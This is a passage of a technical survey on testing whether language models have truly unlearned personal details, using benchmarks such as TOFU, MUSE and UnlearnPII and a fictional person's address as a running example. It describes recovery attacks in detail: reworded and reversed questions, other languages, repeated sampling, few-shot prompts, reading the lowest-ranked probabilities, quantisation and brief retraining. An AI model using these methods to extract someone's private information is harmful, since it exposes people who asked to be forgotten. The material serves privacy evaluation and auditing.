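Before unlearning, the model gives the correct answer, "historical fiction", five times the per-token probability of the false ones. Afterwards, it gives them almost equal probabilities, as the reference model does. If the method goes too far, the false answers become three times as probable as the correct one. A lack of training data about Montenegro would not make "historical fiction" less probable than the false answers, so a ratio of false to correct probability far above the reference model's is an effect of the unlearning itself.

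### Forget quality and what a high p-value means

Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. They then compare the two lists of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_u(r)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_{\text{ref}}(r)$ the same share for the reference. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

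$$D=\max_r\left|F_u(r)-F_{\text{ref}}(r)\right|$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use the p-value itself as the score and call it forget quality. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models. For a model that had not unlearned any of the 20 authors it was meant to forget, the p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$.

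A low p-value is strong evidence that the models differ, but a high one may only mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference. Suppose the largest gap is 0.2. With 400 questions, the p-value is about 0.0000002, and the unlearning has clearly failed. With the 40 questions in the smallest forget set, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.40, and the unlearning passes easily.

The test is even less suited to detecting a single dangerous fact. If the model has forgotten 39 of 40 answers but kept one, such as a home address, that answer can change the gap by at most 1/40, or 0.025, while the test needs a gap of about 0.3 to detect a difference with 40 questions. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so a model that remembers one author's birthplace can match a reference model that happens to get another's right.

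Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi, a much smaller model from another developer, on data about the same authors. When they compared the two models' truth ratios on questions about those authors, the p-value was 0.90. This supports their point that the truth ratio reflects the training data more than the choice of model, but it also means that a p-value of 0.90 does not show that two models are interchangeable.

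Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give an example of forget quality improving without any forgetting. They used gradient ascent to make an eight-billion-weight model forget two authors. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples they print, the model still repeated the original answers word for word. When they scored the original wording instead of the paraphrases, the figure fell to −31.05. (Two lists of 40 ratios cannot give a value below about −22.7, so they must have calculated that figure some other way, but the repeated answers are enough evidence that the model had not forgotten.) A tester who applied the 0.05 threshold would have rejected this model anyway, so the danger is in treating a rise in forget quality as progress.

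### MUSE and its six criteria

TOFU's short questions and answers are unlike most of the text from which models learn about people. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used longer, real texts: BBC news articles published after the base model's release, and the Harry Potter novels, with a base model that had not trained on them. They also made both the original model and the reference by fine-tuning. They judge an unlearned model by six criteria:

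1. It does not continue passages from the forget set word for word.
2. It cannot answer questions about their content.
3. Nobody can tell from its behaviour that the texts were in its training data.
4. It still answers questions about the retain set.
5. It copes with larger forget sets. For the news articles, the researchers went from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens.
6. It copes with several requests in a row, as a company would have to.

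The reference model, which never saw the news articles to be forgotten, scored 20.8 out of 100 for word-for-word overlap with them, compared with 58.4 for the original model. On questions about the articles, it scored 33.1, compared with 63.9 for the original. One method, negative preference optimisation with extra training on the retain set, cut the overlap to 1.2, far below the reference. The resulting model still scored 54.6 on the questions, so a tester who checked only for copied text would have missed that it could discuss most of what it was supposed to forget.

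### The privacy-leakage score

To test the third criterion, Lee and colleagues used membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is usually lower on text the model was trained on than on similar new text. The version they used, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least probable tokens in each passage. They applied it to articles from the forget set and to similar articles that none of the models had been trained on.

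The usual summary of such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random text from one group gets a higher score than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Most papers arrange the scores so that a successful test has an AUC near 1, but in MUSE the scale runs the other way. The AUC there is effectively the probability that a forget-set article looks less familiar to the model than an unseen one. It was close to 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the reference. The privacy-leakage score is the relative difference from the reference:

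$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the reference has an AUC of 0.48. If the unlearned model has 0.72, the score is $(0.72-0.48)/0.48=+50\%$, and the model assigns the forgotten texts unusually low probability. If it has 0.24, the score is $-50\%$, and the model still assigns them too high a probability. A positive score therefore means excessive forgetting, and a negative score means insufficient forgetting. The paper's results mislabel a score of +109.6% for a method called Who's Harry Potter as insufficient forgetting. By the formula, that score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.985, which is excessive forgetting.

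Excessive forgetting is a privacy problem because it makes the forgotten text stand out. Suppose the company lowers the probability of Ana's address so far that the model ranks it last of 1,000 addresses in Corvane. Her specification requires only that the address stay out of the top 50, so the model passes. But anyone who can read the model's probabilities and suspects that it has unlearned her address can find it at the bottom of the list. The company should set a limit at both ends, for example failing the model if the address is among the first 25 or the last 25. The chance of failing by accident would still be one in twenty.

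Lee and colleagues count a score between −5% and +5% as a pass. On the news articles, none of the eight methods passed, and most scored below −90% or above +90%. Plain gradient ascent came closest, at +5.2%, but it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the questions it should still have answered.

### Results since 2024

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on TOFU, and none reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On the larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set. With only 40 questions, however, a p-value of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 0.1, so the model could still answer four more questions correctly than the reference model.

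A year later, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing eight methods on TOFU and scoring each from 0 to 1 for forgetting and for privacy. The privacy score was based on four membership tests, with the reference model set at 1.00. SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, was the best method overall. Its forgetting score of 0.32 almost matched the reference model's 0.31, but its privacy score was only 0.63. Gradient ascent with a retain term had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a privacy score of 0.003. The original model scored 0.10 for privacy, so this method made TOFU's fictional authors easier to detect than they were before unlearning.

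Cho and colleagues compared the models' whole range of answers. They sampled 100 answers to each question from each model and measured how much more probable each model found its own answers than the other model did:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities under the reference and the unlearned model. Identical models score zero. Many unlearned models ended up further from the reference than the original model was. A greater distance does not necessarily mean that they leaked more, since a model that always answers "I don't know" is also far from a reference that guesses.

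Some recent work aims for that kind of refusal. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that, when a prompt mentions the target's name, its internal signals resemble those that precede an answer like "I'm not sure". The paper reports strong suppression on TOFU without using the original training data, so a company would not have to assemble documents about Ana. But the method changes how the model responds to her name, so a good result is evidence only of suppression.

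### When there is no reference model

The company that has to answer Ana's request can't make any of these comparisons. Retraining is too expensive, and Qiu and colleagues add that outside auditors have no access to proprietary training data. If the company could afford to retrain, it could release the retrained model and would not need an unlearning method.

It can still choose a method that did well on a benchmark, but the benchmark may be easier than the real task. In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the information last, in a short round of fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both images and text forgot fine-tuned knowledge faster than knowledge from pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. For fine-tuned knowledge, the model's weights from before fine-tuning already lack the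 target and have lost nothing else. For knowledge from pretraining, the paper proves under certain assumptions that forgetting always damages some other knowledge.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) does not treat even a real reference model as a gold standard, because the model depends on a particular training recipe and other models trained on the same retained data could be equally valid. Comparing several references trained from different random starting points would show how much difference to expect by chance.

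*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the unlearned model, with no reference model. It checks whether the model's outputs on the forgotten examples still show a statistical dependence that training leaves behind. But the test measures only the influence of particular examples, so it could miss Ana's address if the model also learned it from a document that the company never found.

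### Membership tests on ordinary training text

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can run a simple form of membership inference instead of using the reference model. This works much less well on pretraining text than on fine-tuned benchmarks. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried the existing tests on models of up to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to the models seeing a huge amount of text only once or a few times, and to much of the unseen text closely resembling the training data.

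Stronger tests do somewhat better but take much more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to one billion weights. For each attack they used 128 models trained on different random halves of the data, so they could compare the loss on a text between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. With the usual single pass through the data, the AUC, which is higher when the test is more successful, ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. A second pass over half as much data raised it from 0.620 to 0.744 for one small model. They also found no correlation between how easily the test detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A company therefore can't conclude that its model won't reveal an address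 just because a membership test failed to detect it.

Weak tests also make the privacy-leakage score misleading. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a simple loss test on one Pythia model had an AUC of 0.52 for ordinary web pages, which is 0.48 on MUSE's reversed scale. If a reference model scored 0.50, the privacy leakage would be −4%, so the original model would pass without any unlearning. A tester should run the test on the original model first, because a test that can't detect the forget set there gives little information after unlearning.

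A high AUC can also be misleading. On code from GitHub, the same paper's tests scored between 0.79 and 0.85, but a "blind" baseline, which doesn't use the model at all, scored 0.79. The training code evidently differed from the comparison code in ways that had little to do with the model.

### Why a membership test can't prove that the data was there

Suppose Ana obtains the unlearned model's probabilities, finds her address ranked suspiciously high and complains that the company never removed the newsletter. To prove this, she would have to show that a model trained without the newsletter would rarely produce such a result. The chance that such a model would produce it is the test's false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for a large commercial model,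 because that would require retraining the model many times without the data.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts that can't have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may treat them differently for that reason alone. Another idea is to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of the novels would still favor "Harry Potter", because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles.

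There is a sound version of the ranking test. If someone picks a text at random from a set of $N$ equally likely alternatives, and the model has had no contact with the choice, the chance that the true text ranks among the top $k$ is at most

$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

A news site could, for example, hide a random nine-digit number in each article and later check how a model ranks it. Ana's test is similar, with $k=50$ and $N=1{,}000$, but nobody assigned her address at random. A neighbour's blog might mention the accountant on Tallow Lane, and the model could then rank the address highly even if it had never seen the newsletter. The one-in-twenty figure is therefore only a rough guide. A high rank can suggest that the model still holds her address without proving which documents the company kept.

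Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the owner adds to a text before publishing it. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, which would almost never happen by chance. A street address is too short for this second kind of proof.

### Models pretrained in pairs

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built the reference models that are missing for pretraining. They trained pairs of models, with one or eight billion weights, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair was trained only on this text, while the other was also trained on inserted material, including biographies with randomly chosen personal details. They randomly chose how many times each candidate text would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The texts that appeared zero times are a fair comparison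 group because they differ from the rest only by chance. The project took about 200,000 hours of computing on a single type of graphics processor, far more than TOFU needs but within reach of a university with outside support.

The loss test worked better on biographies that had appeared more often in the training data. For the eight-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, its AUC was 0.54 for biographies that had appeared once, 0.65 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.00 for 64. Ana's address was in a newsletter, a leaked list and perhaps a few copies, so a membership test would probably do little better than chance. Timing also mattered, as the finished one-billion-weight model had not memorised the texts when the researchers inserted them only in the first quarter of training. Some people's details may therefore need no unlearning, and a company should check what the original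 model holds before changing it.

Wei and colleagues also tested three unlearning methods on their largest model. They took the biographies that had appeared 256 times, used half as the forget set and tried to preserve the model's performance on the other half. The target for the forget set was the model trained without any insertions, and the target for everything else was the original model. No method reached both targets. All three moved the model towards its target on the forget set, but they also degraded its performance on the biographies it was meant to retain. These runs used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. When the researchers instead used the biographies they wanted to keep, the overall pattern stayed the same, and two of the three methods did worse.

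## Testing whether personal details can still be recovered

A model can do well on forget quality and membership tests and still output one person's address. A tester therefore has to try to recover the address, and the result depends on which methods the tester is allowed to use. The table lists the tests roughly in order of the access and effort they need, and applies each one to Ana Verel's address.

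| Test | What a pass suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | A casual user who asks where Ana lives probably won't find out. | Any other wording. |
| Rephrase or reverse the question | The unlearning covers the fact, not just one sentence about it. | Kinds of question the tester did not think of. |
| Ask in another language | The same holds in the languages tested. | Other languages and scripts. |
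| Sample many answers | The disclosure rate is below a known limit for these questions. | Rare disclosures, and all other questions. |
| Put examples in the prompt | Seeing similar answers is not enough to make the model give the address. | Better examples. |
| Combine the remaining facts | No chain of facts that the tester found leads to her door. | Chains the tester missed, and facts from outside the model. |
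| Read the probabilities, compress the weights or retrain them | Someone with the published weights would need more skill or effort than the tester used. | Stronger methods, and older copies of the weights. |

The tests above the last row need only a chatbot, so they can't separate removal from suppression.

### Direct and rephrased questions

Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, built the UnlearnPII benchmark to measure how much the wording of a question matters. They invented 225 people and wrote ten questions and answers about each, covering 16 kinds of detail, from phone numbers and bank accounts to diseases. They trained Llama 3.1 8B until it had memorised the answers, then tried to make it forget 20 of the people.

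They asked direct questions about those 20 in the training wording, then reworded each question five ways to test whether the forgetting carried over to other phrasings. They also gave one detail about a person and asked for another, or reversed the original question, as in asking who lives at an address. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained the right person's exact detail. The table gives the percentage of questions that produced a leak.

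| Model | Direct | Rephrased | From another detail | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the 20 people | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| PERMU | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.7 | 18.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| DPO with a retain term | 25.0 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 27.5 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer. The model mostly learned to decline questions worded as they were in training, and it leaked three times as often when the researchers reworded them. PERMU perturbs the model's internal representation of the person's name, then trains the model towards the predictions it makes when that representation no longer identifies the person. Parii and colleagues developed PERMUtok, which instead replaces the name's tokens in the text.

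PERMU almost eliminated leaks from direct questions, but 12.3% of reversed questions still produced leaks. A tester who asks only where Ana lives would miss a leak of her name when someone asks who lives at 27 Tallow Lane.

The model that was not trained on the 20 people's data also leaked their details occasionally, because some details, such as usernames, are close enough to the person's name to guess. Comparisons between methods are less reliable than those between types of question, because the researchers tuned PERMUtok but ran the other methods with default settings. They also trained the models to memorise the details far more thoroughly than a model normally would a private person's data.

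### High forget quality with high recovery

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested models that had already passed TOFU's usual test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. Forget quality on the 40 questions about the two ranged from 0.765 to 0.999, far above the 0.05 needed to pass.

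The researchers then put the same 40 questions to each model in eight styles, including role-play, false claims of authority, multiple choice and text completion. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes. The average success rate was between 72.8% and 84.3%, not far below the 87.5% for the unprotected model. The rate for SimNPO, the method with a forget quality of 0.999, was 74.7%.

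These rates overstate how much the models disclosed. Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model that was not trained on the authors, so nobody knows how often guesses would have succeeded. In their main example, a model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from the name. The scoring model also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.739 to an unlearned model's answer that this author's parents were an architect and a journalist, although the training data made them a florist and a game developer. A human reviewer disagreed with the automatic verdict in three of ten hand-picked cases.

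Some recoveries were clearly real, however. One model repeated, word for word, a sentence too long and specific to have been guessed, about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's expertise in sociology had shaped another author's style.

The plainest style, a request for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the elaborate ones. So the conflict with forget quality doesn't depend on clever attacks. Forget quality compares probabilities and doesn't measure what the model writes. For Ana's address, a company should read the model's answers before relying on any statistical score.

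### Other languages and scripts

A company that publishes a model can't control which language people use with it. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tests whether forgetting in one language carries over to others. It uses a translated version of TOFU, which contains the same facts in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck made models forget in one language and measured forget quality in the others, counting a p-value above 0.1 as a pass.

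When Llama 3 8B unlearned in English, it passed in English (0.257), Spanish (0.197), Italian (0.249) and romanised Hindi (0.174), but failed in Hindi script (0.040). When it unlearned in Hindi script, it passed in Hindi script (0.154) but failed in English (0.002), Spanish and Italian. Poor translation is unlikely to explain these differences, as bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the sampled translations in every language.

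Lizzo and Heck also looked for the cause inside the models. They found that the facts depended on a component of the weights shared by all the languages and on smaller parts specific to each. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in every language, while removing a specific part mainly affected its own language. An unlearning method that affects only the English part could therefore leave the facts recoverable in Hindi.

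Failing this test means only that the model's probabilities differed from the reference model's, not that the model disclosed anything. Damage to the model can also cause such a difference. After unlearning in English, the model's general score in Hindi script fell from 0.41 to 0.28, so some of the difference may come from poorer Hindi rather than surviving facts.

Gupta and colleagues looked at written answers instead. They translated their 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial framing, and found leaks in 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. They counted a leak when enough words overlapped with the reference answer, but nobody had checked that threshold against human judgement. Word overlap can easily miss a correct answer in another script, so the zeros are weak evidence that nothing leaked. A tester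 checking Ana's address should list how "Tallow Lane" would appear in each script before counting leaks.

### Many answers to the same question

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many evaluations instead take the most probable token every time, which always gives the same answer. If a model refuses 98% of the time and gives Ana's address the other 2%, such an evaluation will probably record a refusal and pass the model.

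A measure called leak@k, proposed in 2025, deals with this by asking how likely the information is to appear somewhere in $k$ sampled answers. In the simplest case, each answer either discloses the address or doesn't, independently of the others and with the same probability $p$. Then

$$\text{leak@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each answer has a $p=2\%$ chance of disclosing the detail, the chance of at least one disclosure is 18% in ten answers and about 87% in 100. If $p$ is unknown, a tester can estimate the chance of at least one disclosure in $k$ answers by generating more than $k$ answers and calculating the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a disclosure.

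Personal details may still be recoverable even if a test finds no disclosures. By the rule behind Ana's pass threshold, 300 independent answers without a disclosure give 95% confidence that the disclosure rate is below about 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 5%. At a rate of 1%, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of seeing the address at least once. The 3,000 clean answers in Ana's specification lower the limit to about 0.1%, and that person's chance to about 10%. At that lower rate, someone who asked 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of seeing the address.

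The limit still covers only the kinds of question sampled. A model that withholds Ana's address in thousands of answers about where she lives might still reveal it whenever someone asks for directions to her house. The answers must also be independent random samples. If the tester turns off random sampling, 300 repetitions of one question count as one trial.

A tester who pressures a model into guessing an address should record how often every address appears, not just whether the true one does. If a person with no other information collects 100 answers containing 40 different addresses, the correct one may be among them, but the person can't tell which one it is. If "27 Tallow Lane" appears six times and no other address appears more than once, however, it stands out. A model with no information about the correct address that picked at random from 1,000 Corvane addresses would produce the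 right one about once in every 1,000 guesses.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can contain a few worked examples before the real question. Language models tend to continue the pattern in the examples, which can override a learned tendency to refuse. Anyone who can ask the model an ordinary question can do this.

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested recovery in three tiers: direct questions, questions with examples, and questions after further training. They used real emails that a US regulator had made public, from employees of the energy company Enron. They extracted pairs of a person and a personal detail, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the emails together with news articles, and tried 19 unlearning methods. The table shows the percentage of details recovered for some of these methods, with a fifth of the private data as the forget set.

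| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 |
| Fine-tuned only on the news | 0.02 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |

After DPO, the model passed the direct test perfectly, but with examples in the prompt it revealed as much as it had before unlearning. It had learned to refuse but still retained the details. Another method trained the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled between them, and one version of it raised the leak rate for direct questions from 14.5% to 40.7%.

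The examples recovered few addresses after gradient ascent or NPO, but the rates were well below the 5% for the model that was never fine-tuned on the emails. Many work email addresses follow an obvious pattern, so a model that has never seen an address should sometimes guess it. A model that almost never guesses correctly has probably learned to avoid such answers, and the results after further training support this.

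### Whether private details are disconnected from one another

Chen and colleagues describe personal details as "isolated knowledge". They argue that forgetting France might affect what a model knows about Paris, but a phone number has no such connections. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another's, or from a birthday. If this is true of personal details in general, a tester could check each one separately without searching for indirect ways to recover it.

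Numbers that an office assigns at random are unconnected to other facts about a person, but many personal details are not. A home address determines a postcode and is usually the same as a partner's address. An email address often contains a name. Two parents with type O blood will almost always have a child with type O. Hu and colleagues tested their methods on 400 invented people with randomly generated details, so those details were unconnected by design and can't show whether real ones are too.

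In UnlearnPII's tests, most kinds of detail no longer leaked at all after unlearning with PERMUtok, but occupations leaked in 9% of cases, diseases in 6.7% and treatments in 6.2%. Parii and colleagues suggest that such details have richer associations, which give the model several ways to retrieve them. Guessing probably accounts for part of the difference, though, because a model is much more likely to guess a common occupation correctly than a bank account number.

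Chen and colleagues found that details with no logical connection can still be linked inside a model. They unlearned only part of the private data and then tested the rest. Gradient ascent with a retain term cut direct leaks to 0.2% for the details it targeted and 0.4% for those it didn't. After further training, leaks rose back to about 53% for both groups. To explain why the model also forgot untargeted details, the researchers compared gradients, the directions in which training on each detail would change the weights. The more closely an untargeted detail's gradient matched those of the targeted details, the more the model forgot it (a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent). Who had exchanged emails with whom had almost no effect on what the model forgot.

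A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that the model may have learned to stop answering any question in the Enron test's format, whoever it concerned. All the test's questions follow one template, and the retain set consists of news articles, which don't train the model to keep answering such questions. Either way, a company can't assume that unlearning Ana's address leaves other people's details intact, or that details without an obvious connection are independent in the weights.

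### Combining the facts that remain

Even if a model never states Ana's address, it may state other facts that reveal it. Suppose it says in one conversation that she lives in the old post office, and in another that the old post office is at 27 Tallow Lane. A person who sees both answers can work out her address, even if the model doesn't.

Deep unlearning aims to close such routes by removing enough of the supporting facts as well as the target. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do this in three steps. They first search the model for chains of facts that lead from the subject to the answer, using both what the model writes and names that they decode from its internal signals. A second language model then checks whether each chain really supports the target fact. Finally, they choose the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, known in mathematics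 as a minimum cut:

$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t)$$

$C$ must contain at least one fact from every chain, and the penalty for removing fact $t$ is $u(t)$, the model's confidence in that fact.

Two chains of facts might lead to Ana's address (the confidences in brackets are invented). In the first, she lives in the old post office (0.6), which is 27 Tallow Lane (0.9). In the second, she lives with her partner, Marek Dool (0.5), who lives at 27 Tallow Lane (0.8). The method breaks both chains by removing the facts with the lowest total confidence. Here those are the two facts about Ana, which total 1.1, so the address of the old post office and Marek's address remain. But if the model were 90% confident that she lives with Marek, the method would remove his address instead, although he never asked for that. Confidence is a poor measure of which facts a company should keep, so the company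 would have to exempt the facts that its specification protects from removal.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels in each of two models of around 30 billion weights. They chose the novels for their dense family relations. A private person will usually have fewer supporting chains. The score is 0 if the chains are as strong as before unlearning and 1 if all are broken. They also asked each model about facts close to the target and recorded how often its answers stayed the same. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B with NPO and a retain term.

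| What the model unlearned | Chains broken (0 to 1) | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing everything that supports the target broke the chains but ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding facts. The minimum cut was a compromise that left many chains usable. It also can't break a chain that the search missed. In Gemma, the search found no valid chain for 7% of the targets, although a separate map of the novels contained one for every target. In Qwen 3.5 27B, unlearning only the targets with plain gradient ascent already gave a score of 0.80, so the method had also damaged many supporting facts.

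The score measures whether the supporting facts remain in the model, not whether anyone can recover the target from them. UnlearnPII tested recovery by supplying one detail and asking for another. The model unlearned with PERMUtok leaked on 3.8% of these questions, compared with 1.9% for the model never trained on data about these people. There were only about 60 questions, so the difference is roughly one question.

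Ana's tester can list the facts about her that the model still states and check whether someone with a map could use them to find her house. Some of those facts may reveal her address only when combined with a property register or a photograph online. The company cannot remove that possibility by changing the model.

### Reading the probabilities

A tester with access to the weights can see the probability of every possible next token, including those the model would almost never choose. Hu and colleagues used this against unlearning methods that raise the loss on the forget set, because these methods push the correct answer to the bottom of the ranking. For a Canadian postcode, for example, they took the least probable letter or digit at each position, depending on which the format required.

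They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on their 400 invented people and then unlearned the postcodes of five of them. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its other answers, the model answered postcode questions with nonsense and seemed to have forgotten everything. Reading from the bottom of the ranking recovered about 97% of the characters in the postcodes. Although the test covered only five people, the result is still convincing because the same procedure did no better than chance on a model that had never seen the data. It also supports failing Ana's model if her address is among the last 25 of the 1,000 ranked addresses.

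When the researchers took the most probable permitted character instead of the refusal from a model trained to say "I don't know", its average error on birth years, capped at 20 years, fell from about 16 years to about half a year, so the refusals had hidden the answers without removing them. This method was much less effective against NPO. But when the researchers collected many of the NPO model's most probable postcodes, the best was closer to the truth than the best of the same number of random guesses, so some information remained.

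The procedure relies on knowing the format of the answer. A street address has a less rigid format than a postcode, but a tester or attacker with a list of all the addresses in Corvane doesn't need a rigid format.

### Compressing the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight, for example to one of 16 levels. People routinely do this to run a model on a cheaper computer. If unlearning has moved a weight by much less than the distance between two levels, the new weight can round to the same value as the original. Researchers had earlier recovered some unlearned general knowledge in this way.

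Hu and colleagues found that quantisation alone recovered little of the invented personal details. After plain gradient ascent, the errors on birth years and social insurance numbers were identical before and after quantisation to 4 bits. The largest change for NPO was a fall in the error on insurance numbers from 0.87 to 0.78. They see this as evidence that private details behave differently from general knowledge, but a few small forget sets can't establish that, and the strength of the unlearning may matter as much as the kind of information. The test takes little effort, and Ana's specification rightly includes it, because many people who download the weights will run a compressed copy.

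### Retraining the weights

The most demanding test is to train the model briefly and then repeat the questions. This requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, which some companies offer even for models whose weights are private. In the Enron test, Chen and colleagues trained each model on only 50 examples. The NPO model then produced 56.8% of the details, compared with 0.5% under direct questioning beforehand. The model that had never been fine-tuned on the emails produced 13.1% after the same number of passes through the examples. That 13.1% probably reflects guessable email addresses, and perhaps also emails in Llama's original training data, since they have been public for years. The gap between the two models is large enough to show that most of the details were still in the NPO model's weights.

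Invented people give a cleaner comparison. When the researchers tested unlearning on the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's fictional authors, gradient ascent cut the leak rate to zero for direct questions and for questions with examples. After further training, the unlearned model gave 26.2% of the targeted details, compared with 2.1% for a model that had never seen the fictional authors.

RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals for text in the forget set, did best on the Enron data, with 18.3% recovery. That figure came after ten passes through the examples, compared with three for the reference, so RMU's true result may be close to the reference's 13.1%. But RMU also cut the model's score on questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4, and a model that answers most questions badly will disclose less. Chen and colleagues attribute the other methods' failure to shallow changes.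 With NPO, the model's internal signals stayed almost identical to the original's until layer 24 of 28. Chen and colleagues' own method, which acts from layer 20 onwards, reduced recovery to 30–34% without lowering the news score.

Fine-tuning alone can miss details that prompts recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a suggestion by Che and colleagues that adversarial prompts tend to be no more successful than fine-tuning. The Enron results mostly fit this, but one of the shuffled-answer models leaked 38% of the details with examples in the prompt and only 26% after further training. Prompts are also much easier to try, and they are what most strangers would use.

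A realistic attacker has part of the leaked customer list, trains the model on other customers' entries and then asks it for Ana's address. The tester should do the same but leave Ana's entry out of the training examples, because a model just trained on her address will give it whether or not the unlearning worked.

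## Measuring what else the model lost and what it now invents

A company could stop its model from disclosing Ana Verel's address by damaging the model until it answers nothing correctly. Leak tests would not detect the damage, so researchers also measure what the model still knows. They need to read its answers to questions about the forgotten fact too, because a model that no longer gives Ana's true address may give a false one.

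### Neighbours, unrelated facts and general benchmarks

Tests of retained ability differ in how closely their questions relate to the target. The closest questions are about its neighbours, such as Ana's employer or the cellist who shares her name. Others are about unrelated people and places. Even more distant tests use general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of school and university subjects.

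TOFU combines several scores into one figure called model utility. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe it as a harmonic mean. It uses three measures (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and the truth ratio) on each of three groups of questions (the retained fictional authors, real authors and world facts). With nine scores $m_1,\dots,m_9$, this gives

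$$\text{MU}=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/m_i}$$

A single low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean. If eight scores are 0.6 and the ninth falls to 0.1, model utility is 0.39, while an ordinary average would be 0.54. But each of the nine scores is an average over many questions. If the model scores zero on 5% of the questions behind one score, which could be all the questions about one author, that score falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and model utility falls only from 0.600 to 0.597.

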